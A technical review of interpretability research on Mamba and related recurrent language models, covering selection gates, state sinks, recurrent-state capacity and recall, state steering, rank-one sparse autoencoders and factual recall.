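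Capacity still matters. When the question comes last, the model has to store every entry it might need. Even when the question comes first, a model with poor gating can fail because it also writes the other numbers to its state, leaving less capacity for the target. The decline in accuracy on long marked phonebooks also suggests that the model has difficulty keeping a number even when it can identify that number early.

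The marked prompt changes when the relevant entry can be identified, but it also makes the task easier. Only one entry carries the word "target", so a model could find that entry without comparing any names, which may partly explain the higher accuracy. Gate patching is stronger evidence because the prompt in the patched run never contains the word, although the new gate values come from a run whose prompt does.

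Yarden and colleagues suggest two possible causes for the late gates. Ordinary training may reward predicting from nearby text more than using distant information. Or the cause may be the design, because each gate depends on one token's vector, and it takes many layers to bring distant context into that vector. They did not retrain a model to distinguish between these explanations.

*On the Importance of Gating* (2026) gives some theoretical support for the idea that training matters. It analyses a simplified recurrent model in which the state decays at the same rate at every token. If the decay is fast, training favours memorising answers in the weights over retrieving them from the text. When the relevant tokens are far from the query, the model needs to start with very slow decay to learn retrieval in a reasonable time. But the model has no input-dependent gate, so it can't explain why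 the gates in Mamba-2 respond late.

The evidence is also limited to an artificial task and two Mamba-2 models. Yarden and colleagues did not test Mamba-1, which computes its gates after the convolution. They expect similar behaviour in Mamba-3, but the available models were too small for the task.

### The state sink

Jiang and Zhang started from a pattern in the gates rather than a failure on a task. In Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, many gates respond strongly to boundary tokens, such as newlines and the beginning-of-sequence token (BOS), a pattern they call the state sink. It resembles the reset at document boundaries that Gu and Dao expected, but a strong response doesn't prove that the model uses it to reset anything.

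To find the units responsible, Jiang and Zhang measured s_t, the gate's value before softplus, on 30 documents from Wikipedia. The units are channels in Mamba-1 and heads in Mamba-2. For each unit, they computed the average s_t on four classes of token (BOS, newlines, punctuation and words that follow a space) and subtracted the unit's average on other tokens. They labelled a unit a BOS specialist if the difference exceeded 0.5 only for BOS, and a dual unit if it exceeded 0.5 for two classes.

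In Mamba-1, BOS specialists make up 19% of channels in the smallest model and 29% in the largest. In Mamba-2 they make up only 5% to 8% of heads. Dual heads are much more common in the larger Mamba-2 models, at 27% to 35%.

Jiang and Zhang then removed the specialists' output by setting the output gate to zero, and measured the rise in the model's loss, in nats, on the first eight tokens after BOS. A rise of 1 nat means the probability of the right token falls by a factor of about 2.7 on average. In the 130-million-parameter Mamba-1 model, removing the specialist channels raised the loss by 3.76 nats more than removing the same number of random channels. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the difference was 2.13 nats. In Mamba-1, the gates' response to BOS therefore identifies channels that matter for predicting the text after it.

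### Two sets of heads

Mamba-2 is less straightforward. Jiang and Zhang compared the BOS specialists with the same number of heads chosen for having the strongest gate activations. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, which has 5,120 heads, each set contains 254 heads. The two sets share only 13, about as many as two random sets of that size would share.

The table gives the rise in loss, in nats, from removing the chosen heads compared with removing the same number of random heads. A negative number means the chosen heads mattered less than the random ones.

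| Heads removed | 1.3B, after BOS | 1.3B, newlines | 2.7B, after BOS | 2.7B, newlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All BOS specialists | 0.81 | 1.76 | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| All of the most active heads | 3.22 | 8.24 | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| Only the heads in both sets | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 3.40 |
| Specialists, without the shared heads | −1.11 | −1.29 | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Most active heads, without the shared heads | 2.01 | 3.53 | −0.16 | 1.68 |

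The most active heads have a larger effect than the specialists in every column. The few shared heads account for only part of this. Without them, at least one set still has a clear effect in each column, and which one depends on the model and on the tokens that Jiang and Zhang scored. They conclude that a search based on the gates can find an important group of heads, but that it may not be the only important group.

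Similar gate responses do not imply similar functions either. The dual heads respond to BOS and newlines in nearly the same way, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, but random heads from the same layers reach 0.82 to 0.86. When Jiang and Zhang removed the dual heads from the larger model, its loss on newlines in Wikipedia text was 5.79 nats lower than when they removed random heads. Removing the BOS specialists made the loss 7.42 nats higher than removing random heads.

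Jiang and Zhang suggest that the difference between Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 comes from the shared gate, which may force a head to handle several kinds of boundary at once. To test whether larger units merely blur the specialists together, they grouped Mamba-1 channels at random. The share of BOS specialists stayed near 29%, far above the 5% in Mamba-2, so blurring is an unlikely explanation. But the two models also differ in state size and other respects, so the test doesn't establish that the shared gate is the cause.

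### Changing the gates or removing the output

Jiang and Zhang chose the specialists by their gates, so they also checked whether the gates explain the effect of removing these heads. In Mamba-2, they either removed the part of Δ that depends on the token, leaving only the learned bias, or replaced Δ with a median value. Neither intervention changed the loss by more than 0.16 nats. Removing the same heads' output raised it by 1.49 to 7.32 nats, depending on the model and the tokens scored. A rise of 0.16 nats divides the probability of the right token by about 1.2, and a rise of 7.32 nats divides it by about 1,500.

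The specialist heads therefore matter, but their special response to BOS explains little of the damage. A head with a constant gate still writes to its state, decays it and reads from it, and B and C still depend on the text. Jiang and Zhang did not preregister this comparison, but added it while revising the paper.

Changing Δ had a much larger effect in Mamba-1, raising the loss after BOS by 3.02 nats in the smallest model and 1.71 in the largest. But there Jiang and Zhang set the whole gate to zero, including the bias. A channel whose gate is zero at every token writes nothing to its state, so this is close to removing the channel's output, which raised the loss by 3.97 and 1.87 nats. Replacing the gate with its median is a fairer comparison with Mamba-2, and it raised the loss after BOS by only 0.30 and 0.39 nats.

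The BOS specialists also matter for retrieval. Jiang and Zhang placed one fact in a text of 1,024 tokens and counted a trial as a success if the model gave the correct answer's tokens a high enough probability. The largest Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 models both succeeded in 30 of 30 trials. With the specialists removed, neither succeeded in any. Removing one random set of the same size left all 30 successes intact.

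A random set is a weak control because it may contain mostly inactive units. Jiang and Zhang therefore also removed an equal number of non-specialists with the strongest gate activations in each layer. In Mamba-1, retrieval again failed every time, so the specialists are not uniquely important there. In Mamba-2, all 30 trials still succeeded, so the specialists are harder to replace for retrieval than the loss measurements suggest. Jiang and Zhang do not report a retrieval test for the second set of 254 heads, so it is unclear whether the two sets are interchangeable for retrieval.

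### Differences from attention sinks

In a transformer, an attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives much of the attention from many heads even though it contains little information. Softmax encourages this because a head's weights must sum to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful. The first token's value vectors tend to be small, so attending to it changes the output very little.

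Unlike attention weights, selection gates don't have to sum to one across tokens, so a high Δ at BOS doesn't reduce any other token's gate. The state is still empty at BOS, so a high Δ there can't clear it, though a high Δ at a later newline could.

Jiang and Zhang also argue that attention-sink heads are replaceable, whereas state-sink heads are necessary. They cite an experiment by Qiu and colleagues in which adding a gate reduced average attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. But that experiment changed the architecture rather than removing heads from a trained model. When Jiang and Zhang removed the heads that attend strongly to BOS from four Pythia transformers, the loss rose by 0.59 to 2.22 nats more than when they removed random heads. The effect in Mamba is similar, so the contrast is weaker than they suggest.

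A third kind of sink appears in the hidden attention matrix. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues, 2026) computed this matrix for 200 channels in each layer of Falcon-Mamba-7B, a Mamba-1 language model. The first token's weight grew with depth and dominated in the last layers.

A high Δ at the first token is not enough to produce this pattern, because the weights in this matrix also depend on C and on Δ at later tokens. With A = −1 and B = C = 1, a first token with Δ = 2 has a weight of 0.00009 after 100 tokens with Δ = 0.1. If Δ is instead 0.2 at the first token and 0.001 at the next 100, the first token's weight is 0.18, about 2,000 times as large.

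Nguyen and colleagues explain the pattern with a theorem about an idealised Mamba, in which all channels share one gate and the layers form a continuous process. Under these and some further conditions, the vectors of later tokens almost always move towards the first token's direction or its opposite. Their model leaves out the short convolution and the output gate, so the theorem is only a possible explanation for the trend in Falcon-Mamba.

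The choice of measure also affects which units count as sinks. Jiang and Zhang compared their BOS specialists with the top units on four other measures of sink behaviour. The shared units made up only 7% to 15% of the combined sets, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

### Why the same gate matters in one test and not in another

The interventions on Δ in Mamba-2 differ in almost every respect:

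| | Yarden and colleagues | Jiang and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | All heads in all layers | About 250 BOS specialists |
| Tokens | The ten digits of the target number | The whole text |
| Change to Δ | Values from another prompt, or the same values multiplied by a constant | A value that no longer depends on the token |
| Measured outcome | Recall of a ten-digit number from a long list | Loss on the first eight tokens after BOS, and on newlines |
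| Effect | Accuracy moves between near zero and near perfect | At most 0.16 nats |

Yarden and colleagues changed how strongly the model wrote one number relative to the others. In a long list of similar entries, this balance can determine which number the model recalls. Jiang and Zhang held the gate constant across tokens in about 5% to 8% of the heads and left the other heads unchanged. They also measured the loss just after the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, where a constant gate may be sufficient because the model has read few tokens and has little older information to preserve.

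The results are therefore compatible. Δ can control what a model remembers when many tokens compete for space in the state, but a strong gate response can still be unimportant for the predictions that follow. An analyst can use a high Δ to choose where to intervene, but needs to run the intervention to learn whether the gate matters for the task.

Jiang and Zhang report that retrieval fails when they remove the BOS specialists, but not whether it fails when the heads are kept but their Δ is held constant. That experiment would connect the two papers most directly. If retrieval failed, the heads' response to individual tokens would matter for retrieval even though it hardly affects the loss after BOS. If retrieval still worked, the specialists would be necessary for some other reason, such as what they write to the state or read from it.

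## The recurrent state

The selection gates determine how strongly each token enters the recurrent state, but the state stays the same size however many tokens the model processes. Mamba-2.8B has 64 blocks, each with 5,120 channels of 16 slots, so its state contains 5,242,880 numbers. Pythia-2.8B, a transformer with about as many parameters, has 32 layers and a residual stream of width 2,560. For every token, each layer stores a key and a value of that length, which adds 2 × 2,560 × 32 = 163,840 numbers to the KV cache. The cache is therefore as large as Mamba's state at 32 tokens and a hundred times as large at 3,200.

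The crossover, where a transformer's cache reaches the size of Mamba's state, doesn't depend on model size. A transformer with L layers of width D adds 2DL numbers to its cache per token. A Mamba with 2L blocks, each with 2D channels of N slots, stores 4DLN numbers at any context length, which equals the transformer's cache at 2N tokens. The released Mamba-2 models have 128 slots per channel, so their crossover comes at 256 tokens. Many newer transformers share keys and values between heads, which shrinks the cache, so the crossover comes at a longer context.

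### Storage and copying

Mamba's state can hold information about more than 32 tokens because a KV cache is an inefficient way to store text. Pythia's cache stores 163,840 numbers for each token, although about 16 bits would be enough to identify it.

Counting gives an upper limit on exact copying. A model that can copy any text of n tokens must be in a different state after each possible text. With a vocabulary of V tokens there are Vⁿ such texts, and a state of b bits has 2ᵇ possible values, so

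n ≤ b / log₂ V

*Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (Hossain, Logan and colleagues, 2025) credits *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi and colleagues, 2024) with establishing an upper bound on the length of text that Mamba can copy exactly. Counting the possible states gives a limit of about 5.4 million tokens for Mamba-2.8B, with 16 bits per number and a vocabulary of 50,000.

Real models fail much earlier. Waleffe and colleagues (2024), among others, found that recall gets worse as texts grow longer, and Yarden and colleagues' phonebook models lost a ten-digit number even when the question came first. The number of bits in the state therefore can't explain these failures. The model also has to arrange what it stores so that it can read out one item at a later token without the rest.

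Suppose that a head has stored K pairs without any decay, each value x_j under a key b_j of length 1. Reading with the key b_i gives

h b_i = x_i + Σ_(j≠i) (b_j · b_i) x_j

The sum is interference from the other pairs. For random keys with N entries, each dot product is typically about 1/√N in size, so the interference is about √((K − 1)/N) times as large as the value being retrieved. With N = 64 and four pairs, this ratio is 0.22. If 60 filler tokens also write to the state at full strength, the ratio rises to 0.99, so the model can fail with only four pairs because the interference from filler is too large. If the model writes the filler at a tenth of the strength, the ratio falls back to 0.24.

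### Four pairs among distractors

Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, a preliminary preprint from September, tested this case with very small models. They first measured how well one-layer models with a state of 1,024 numbers could recall up to 32 key–value pairs. A simple reimplementation of Mamba-2 recalled 8 pairs perfectly and 32 pairs with 59% accuracy. The official Mamba-2 code reached 87% on 32 pairs, and 100% when they enlarged the state by raising the number of slots from 16 to 64.

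In the next test, two-layer models received only four key-value pairs, followed by filler tokens and one of the keys. In 45 trials, with texts of 64, 128 and 256 tokens, the accuracy of Mamba-2, RWKV-7 and Gated DeltaNet stayed between 1.4% and 2.3%, where guessing gives 1.9%. An attention model scored 100% every time.

Accuracy was no better at 64 tokens than at 256, as it should have been if the state simply faded with time. Boesch and Wee conclude that the models never learned to store the pairs and ignore the filler, because a single answer at the end of a long text provides very little signal for training the gates. To test this, they changed only the training, randomly varying the distance between the pairs and the question so that some examples were easy. A Gated DeltaNet with a short convolution then reached 100% on the same task.

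Success depended on the random seed. Under this training, 7 of 10 runs exceeded 80% accuracy. With the distance fixed at its maximum, only 1 of 10 did, even though Boesch and Wee gave those runs several questions per text. At 256 tokens, with decoy pairs that reused the same keys, random distances failed in all nine runs, while gradually increasing the distance worked in four of five. At 512 tokens, the gradual schedule failed in all six runs, but a version that increased the distance only while the model kept answering correctly succeeded in all six of its runs.

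These results show that a fixed-size state doesn't rule out this kind of retrieval, and that a failed model may have needed different training. They are weaker evidence about Mamba itself, because every recurrent model trained with varied distances in these experiments was a Gated DeltaNet. Most of them were bidirectional, so they also read the text backwards, although 5 of 10 left-to-right runs succeeded too. Boesch and Wee didn't look inside the state, so accuracy at chance level shows that the models failed to learn the task, but not that filler had overwritten the pairs. In a companion paper, they report that a similar schedule helps models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, but that these models still fail on tokens outside the range used in training.

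Researchers disagree about whether recurrent models can recall pairs without a short convolution. In these experiments, a better learning rate raised the accuracy of Gated DeltaNet without a convolution from 52% to 87% on 32 pairs. Mamba-2 without a convolution stayed below 18% at every learning rate tested, so the answer may depend on the architecture.

### Reconstructing a text from the state

Hossain and colleagues asked which parts of a text Mamba loses first. They ran a text through a frozen Mamba and kept only the final recurrent states and the last few inputs to the short convolutions, which are all the model carries forward. They then trained a second Mamba, the decoder, to start from these values and write out the original text. They trained a separate decoder for each text length from 4 to 256 tokens and for several model sizes from 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

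Each reconstruction's score is its word overlap with the original, on a scale from 0 to 100. The smallest model scored 98.6 at 4 tokens, 85.0 at 128 and 66.6 at 256. The shortest texts are a weak test of the recurrence, because the saved convolution inputs cover about four tokens. At 256 tokens, this model's state has about 2,300 numbers for each token (24 blocks × 1,536 channels × 16 slots, divided by 256), so it has enough space to store the text.

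To find out what was missing, Hossain and colleagues counted how often each token appeared in the reconstruction and in the original:

omission rate = 1 − (count in reconstruction) / (count in original)

In news text of 256 tokens, numbers were omitted more often than any other part of speech, at a rate of 50.8% for the smallest model and 22.7% for the largest. Among names, those of organisations were omitted most often (35.8% and 12.3%). Mathematical problems were reconstructed much less accurately than web pages (41.6 against 69.7 for the smallest model), and tweets in African American Vernacular English somewhat less accurately than versions of the same tweets in Standard American English (59.7 against 65.3). When the model got a number wrong, it usually got most of the digits wrong.

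The decoder complicates the interpretation because it is itself a language model. It can often use grammar to fill in a "the" that the state has lost, but not a lost telephone number. A high omission rate for numbers may therefore reflect how unpredictable they are, as well as how poorly the state stores them. The same problem affects the most extreme result, in which the smallest model scored 66.5 on ordinary text of 256 tokens and 0.5 on random number tokens, since the decoder can exploit patterns in ordinary text that random numbers lack. Hossain and colleagues found higher omission rates for texts to which Mamba assigns low probability, which either explanation would lead us to expect.

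They acknowledge that some errors may come from the decoder, but argue that these can't be serious because the method reproduces earlier findings on text length and model size. The decoder errors may be more serious than they argue. At 64 and 256 tokens, the model with 790 million parameters did better than the one with 1.4 billion, even though its state is smaller. Imperfect training of the larger decoder could easily produce this.

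They attribute the losses to Mamba forgetting what was rare in its training data. In a sample of that data, each distinct number occurred 14 times on average, while each distinct determiner, such as "the", occurred about 16,000 times. But rarity is at most part of the reason, because the larger model also omitted punctuation unusually often, and punctuation marks occurred 584 times each, more than verbs or adjectives.

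If a decoder recovers a name, the state contained the name or at least strong hints of it. Failure to recover it is weaker evidence that the name is gone, because the state may still hold it in a form the decoder hasn't learned to extract.

### The beginning and the end of a list

Hossain and colleagues also report in their text that the reconstructions omit early tokens up to six times as often as late ones, but the figure caption states the opposite. One would expect a decaying state to favor recent tokens. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) also reports an advantage for the first items in a list.

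The prompts consist of 8 to 128 short statements, such as "Mike likes Sara. Olivier likes Alice.", followed by the start of one of them, "Mike likes", for the model to complete. Falcon-Mamba-7B completed the first and last statements more accurately than those in the middle. Human memory shows the same U-shaped curve, and psychologists call the two advantages primacy and recency.

To explain primacy, Airlangga and colleagues looked for channels that keep early information. For each slot, they multiplied the decay factors from the second token to the end of the list, which gives the fraction of the first token's write that survives. A channel counted as long-term memory if at least 70% survived in more than 70% of its slots. These channels clustered in a few layers, especially layer 17. Erasing what they held at the first statement, by setting their decay factors to zero there, sharply reduced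 recall of that statement. Erasing the same number of random channels had little effect.

The intervention shows that the model needs these channels to recall the first statement. The random control is weak, though, because most other channels would have lost that statement by the end of the list anyway. Slow decay also can't explain why the model recalls the first statement better than the middle ones. A later write passes through fewer decays, so a slot that keeps 70% of the first token keeps at least 70% of every token after it. Another experiment by Airlangga and colleagues suggests that the first statement may instead benefit from entering an empty memory, since the state normally starts at zero. When they filled the state of layer 31 with random positive numbers before the text began, recall in the middle of the list improved and the curve became flatter.

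Some Mamba-2 heads forget almost nothing. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) reports that three of the first eight heads in layer 38 of a 370-million-parameter model retain more than 99% of what the first token wrote to the state after 8,000 tokens. With A = −1, this would require an average gate of about a millionth. According to the paper, 8,000 tokens rarely overload the state, so the model could learn to predict text well without learning to forget. When the text exceeds the training length, the mean and variance of these heads' states grow explosively.

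The recency effect in Falcon-Mamba is fragile. When Airlangga and colleagues put random tokens between the list and the question, accuracy fell at every position in the list. It fell most for the last statements, which had benefited from having little text after them.

Recall in the middle of the list was also worse when every statement used the same verb. Airlangga and colleagues attribute this to the selection gate and write in their abstract that repetition makes the model forget more. But they measured a smaller average gate in artificial sequences where one token recurred often, which means the model wrote new tokens more weakly but forgot old ones more slowly. If this also happens in the lists, the middle statements suffer from weak writing rather than faster forgetting. A simpler possible explanation is that repeating the verb removes a clue. Both words in "Mike loves" help the model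 find the right statement when each statement has its own verb, but only the name helps when all the verbs are the same.

### State tracking

Mamba cannot do some computations however large its state is. One is parity, which means determining whether a text has contained an even or odd number of ones. On a long run of ones the answer must keep alternating, but a Mamba channel applies the same decay, between 0 and 1, and the same write at every step, so its state drifts towards a fixed value. A channel could alternate if a one multiplied its state by −1. Grazzi and colleagues (2025) allow such negative multipliers in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, and Mamba-3 can get the same effect by rotating its state half a turn. Tracking permutations, such as the positions of shuffled cups, is harder because the order of the swaps matters. Mamba's decays act on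 each slot separately, and multiplying them in a different order gives the same result. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) analyse this limit in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*. To overcome it, a model needs updates that mix the slots. DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet multiply the old state by I − βkkᵀ, where k is the new token's key and β sets how much the model erases. With β = 2 and k = (1, −1)/√2, this matrix swaps two slots exactly. The usual versions keep β below 1, so they need an extended range to make the swap. RWKV-7 also mixes slots, and DeltaProduct applies several such steps for each token.

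### Steering through the state

Researchers can also change the state and watch the effect. Paulo and colleagues computed steering vectors from the recurrent state as they did from the residual stream, by taking the difference between two averages. Adding these vectors to the state changed how both Mamba and RWKV-v5 answered the same multiple-choice questions.

Because the state carries over from token to token, adding a vector to it once can affect a whole reply. Paulo and colleagues showed this with RWKV-v5. They computed one vector from the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English" and added it at the last token before the reply. Asked for a story about dogs, the model wrote it in French. A vector made from instructions to write about hate and about love produced a story about sullen, unfriendly dogs. These individual examples don't show how often the method works. They also don't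 show that the added vector persists for long, because once a story has begun in French, the French text already written makes the model likely to continue in French.

Steering the state and the residual stream together usually changed behaviour slightly more than steering only one, but less than the two separate effects combined. For survival instinct in Mamba, adding state steering slightly weakened the response. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the residual vector already changes the state, so steering the state further in the same direction has little effect.

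This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The recurrence is linear as long as the gates stay fixed, so two changes to the state add up. Something else must limit their joint effect, such as the gates, a normalisation step or the measure used. Paulo and colleagues measured changes in probability, which level off near 1. Suppose a model shows a behaviour with probability 0.70, and each kind of steering adds 0.8 to its log-odds. Each alone raises the probability to 0.84, a gain of 0.14. Together they raise it to 0.92, a gain of 0.22 instead of 0.28, even though their effects on the log-odds add exactly. Measuring log-odds, or steering the stream while holding the state at its original values, would help separate these explanations.

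### Replacing a single write

A steering vector changes the whole state at once. In *WriteSAE*, a single-author preprint from May 2026, Jack Young tries to replace only what one token writes to it. He uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and calls its learned features atoms.

The atoms of an ordinary residual-stream SAE are vectors, but each token writes a matrix to a head's state. For example, if a token stores the value (3, 1) under the key (1, 0), it adds a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (0, 0). Every such write has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of one vector. A researcher can flatten the state into a long vector and train an ordinary SAE on it, but this SAE might learn an atom with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). No single token could have written that matrix, because its rows point in different directions. A researcher could still insert it into the state, but it would represent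 a mixture of writes.

Young therefore builds every atom as the product of two vectors, v_i w_iᵀ, where w_i acts as the key and v_i as the value. In the model he mainly studies, the state of a head is a 128 × 128 table of numbers, so making atoms rank-one also reduces the parameters for each from 16,384 to 256. The SAE learns to approximate the state, minus its average, as a sum of 32 atoms from a dictionary of 2,048.

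The main model is Qwen3.5-0.8B, a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet layers, and the main dictionary belongs to head 4 of layer 9. Only 316 of its atoms were active on held-out text. One atom responds to punctuation next to numbers in lists, another to pieces of proper names that have just appeared, and a third to the continuation of factual statements.

### The replacement test

Young's test puts an atom to use inside the model, in four steps.

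1. At a token where the SAE is active, he picks the atom with the largest activation.
2. He subtracts the token's own write from the state and adds the atom, scaled by its activation.
3. He lets the model finish its computation and measures the KL divergence between its new prediction and the original one.
4. He repeats this with the write deleted and nothing in its place, and with a random atom at the same scale.

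Over 4,851 positions in three layers, the atom's prediction was closer to the original than deletion's in 92.4% of cases. The other active heads in layer 9 scored between 83% and 93%, so head 4 is not exceptional. In one head of Mamba-2-370M, the atom's prediction was closer in 88.1% of 2,500 cases.

Doing better than deletion is a modest standard, and the size of the improvement varied by layer. In layer 9, the median divergence was 0.40 nats with the atom, 1.09 with deletion and 2.02 with a random atom, so the atom's median was less than half that of deletion. In layers 1 and 17, the atom lowered the median by little more than a quarter, from 2.82 to 2.07 and from 2.58 to 1.82 respectively. Even with the atoms that most resemble the model's own writes, replacing a write changed the model's top prediction about 42% of the time, compared with 70% for deletion. Elsewhere the preprint reports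 median divergences below 0.001 for such atoms, with the top prediction unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with the larger figures.

It is also unclear whether an atom works because it resembles the write it replaces. Young sorts atoms by their cosine similarity to the model's own writes, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no resemblance. Similar atoms, which he calls registers, beat deletion 91.4% of the time, and dissimilar ones, which he calls bundles, beat it 89.0% of the time. This difference could be chance. One bundle with a similarity of about 0.01 beat deletion 94% of the time. The SAE learns from the accumulated state rather than from individual writes, so an atom may help by restoring something the state usually contains at that kind of point in the text.

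The preprint also supports the rank-one design by comparing it with ordinary, flattened SAEs. Young took a flattened SAE's reconstruction of the state, reduced it to its main rank-one part and inserted that instead. In Gated DeltaNet this worked as well as his own method (91.36% against 91.25%). In Mamba-2 his method did better, with 82.85% against 76.30% in an earlier and smaller run. A rank-one atom is easier to interpret as a single write, but an SAE can produce a usable replacement without being trained that way.

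### Predicting the effect on the output

Young also derives a formula for what a small added atom does to the score of a possible next token. Take two runs of Gated DeltaNet that differ only in that one state contains an extra ε v_i w_iᵀ. If the later writes are the same in both runs, they cancel when one subtracts one state from the other. What remains is the extra atom, which shrinks by the forget gate α at each later token. The delta rule also erases part of it whenever a later key resembles w_i, but the formula ignores this. When a later token reads the state with its query q, the change in the logit is approximately

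Δlogit ≈ ε · G · (w_i · q) · (v_i · W_U[token])

Here G is the product of the forget gates since the edit, and W_U[token] is the token's row of the unembedding matrix. For example, if ε is 1, the gate is 0.9 for ten tokens (G = 0.35), the match between the query and the atom's key is 0.5, and the last product is 2, the logit rises by 0.35. The last product leaves out the head's output projection and all later layers. The derivation in the appendix includes their influence in G instead.

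The formula fits the measured changes with a median R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. According to the appendix, Young estimated G from those same changes by least squares, separately for each combination of prompt, atom and output token, although the main text describes the formula as having no fitted parameters. Because G is fitted separately for each combination, a good fit mainly shows that the effect grows in proportion to the size of the edit. The fit is also good only for the tokens that the edit affects most, and R² falls to about 0.05 for the 50th most affected token.

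In a stricter test, Young used the formula to choose a direction that should raise a given token's logit, and wrote it into the state at one position. The logit moved in the predicted direction in 84.6% of 2,000 trials. The formula predicted the size of the change very poorly, with a correlation of 0.16 and an R² of −0.06, meaning its predictions were less accurate than always predicting the average.

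He then used the formula to influence generated text. He wrote the chosen direction into the state at three consecutive positions, at three times the strength of the model's own write, and checked whether the target token appeared in the next 20 tokens. For targets that the model had originally ranked between 100th and 1,000th, this raised the share of trials in which the target appeared from 33.3% to 100% of 300. For the three other groups of targets, all much less likely or out of context, the rate stayed at zero. At half that strength, the rate for the first group was 66.7%. All these rates are exact multiples of a third, which suggests that large blocks of trials had the same outcome and that the effective sample is much smaller than 300.

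Removing an atom's contribution had a clear but tiny effect. At 150 positions where one atom was active, removing its contribution lowered the log probability of the token that the atom most promotes by a median of 0.116 nats. That token ranked about 68,000th in the model's predictions before the edit, so the change could hardly affect what the model writes.

Young describes these edits as, to his knowledge, the first steering of this kind in a recurrent layer. Paulo and colleagues had already steered the states of Mamba and RWKV in 2024, but WriteSAE is new in trying to edit the state one write at a time.

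### Where the method fails

The preprint reports several failures. The table compares results of the replacement test across architectures. The middle column gives the median similarity between the register atoms and the model's own writes. In the last column, 50% means substituting the atom is no better than deletion.

| Model | Similarity to the model's writes | Atom beats deletion |
|---|---|---|
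| Gated DeltaNet (Qwen3.5-0.8B) | 0.262 | 92.4% |
| Mamba-2-370M | 0.058 | 88.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet (Qwen3.5-4B) | 0.152 | 48% |
| DeltaNet-1.3B | 0.997 | 48.3% |
| RWKV-7-1.5B | 0.180 | 45.3% |

In DeltaNet, a few atoms match the model's writes almost perfectly, yet the test fails. The version Young tested has no decay, so its state accumulates all writes since the start of the text. He suggests that the atoms capture the average direction of these writes rather than the direction of the latest one. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the SAE reconstructs the state more accurately than in the small model, but its atoms are useless as replacements. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the atoms match units the model uses.

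Mamba-2 passes the replacement test, but the rest of the method doesn't work on it. The logit formula has an R² of −0.07 there, and 3,600 attempts to use it to steer generated text had no effect. Young attributes this to differences in how the two architectures gate and read their states.

He also attributes the weak similarity in Mamba-2 to the shape of its writes. According to the preprint, Gated DeltaNet writes rank-one tables, while Mamba-2 makes a diagonal update. This is a mistake about Mamba-2. Its recurrence, in the form that Boesch and Wee also give, is

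h_t = a_t h_(t−1) + Δ_t B_t x_tᵀ

The last term is a product of two vectors, like a write in Gated DeltaNet. "Diagonal" describes the decay, which scales each slot without mixing it with others. The preprint itself gives the state of a Mamba-2 head as a 128 × 64 table of numbers, and its random control for Mamba-2 multiplies two vectors to get a table of that shape.

The error matters because Young concludes that the rank of a model's writes determines how closely atoms can match them. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 both make rank-one writes, so rank can't explain why the similarity is 0.262 in Gated DeltaNet and 0.058 in Mamba-2. The similarity also falls from 0.262 to 0.085 between the smallest and largest Qwen models, which use the same kind of write. Since the preprint describes the Mamba-2 atoms as diagonal too, it is not clear exactly what Young inserted into the state in the 88.1% test.

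Finally, the atoms are unstable across training runs. When Young retrained the same SAE from a different random start, he found similar numbers of registers and bundles, but fewer than 1% of the atoms reappeared with a cosine similarity above 0.9. An atom for list punctuation in one dictionary may have no close counterpart in another. It is therefore risky to treat any single atom as a natural unit of Mamba's memory.

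## Where factual knowledge is recalled and edited

The recurrent state holds information from the current text, but facts that the text doesn't contain have to come from the model's weights. If a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", it must have learned this fact in training. Researchers split such a fact into a subject (Beats Music), a relation (is owned by) and an object (Apple). The model has to retrieve information about the subject and move it to the final token, "by", where it predicts the object.

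### The account from transformers

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces how GPT-2 and GPT-J recall facts. Early and middle MLP layers add many facts about the subject to the residual vector at the subject's last token. Information about the relation then reaches the final position, where attention heads in upper layers use it to extract the right attribute from the subject. When Geva and colleagues decoded the enriched vector into words, nearly half of the 50 top-scoring tokens were related to the subject. In GPT-2, setting ten consecutive early MLP updates to zero cut this share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%. For 68.2% of GPT-2's queries, at least one attention layer's update to the final position had the answer as its top token.

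This account doesn't fit every transformer. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, studied 17 models and found that in Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model based on Qwen, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs at the subject's last token. Their results conflicted in part, because restoring the early attention outputs had a large effect but severing them changed little. Attention's role became clear only when they zeroed the outputs of five consecutive layers. Still, if transformers differ this much, comparing Mamba with one transformer can't show how Mamba differs from transformers in general.

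### Activation patching on Mamba-2.8B

Sen Sharma and colleagues compared Mamba-2.8B with Pythia-2.8B on 400 facts from six relations, such as a person's occupation or a company's headquarters. They replaced the subject of each fact with another, as in the Michael Jordan example from the first section, then restored activations from the original run.

Restoring the residual vector recovered the answer at the subject's last token in the early and middle layers, as in GPT models, and at the prompt's last token in the late layers. The late-layer result is unsurprising because the vector there already contains most of the computation. At the prompt's last token, restoring the vector had almost no effect up to about block 46 of 64 and recovered the answer fully after that. The change between the two locations was less abrupt in Pythia.

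They then restored individual parts of the block, across ten consecutive blocks at a time. The recurrence's output had a strong effect only at the prompt's last token, much like attention in a transformer. The output gate had slightly more effect at the subject's last token, but its effect was very weak even there. The whole block's output mattered at both tokens. In Pythia, the MLP outputs matter at the subject's last token but not at the prompt's last token, and no part of a Mamba block specialises in this way.

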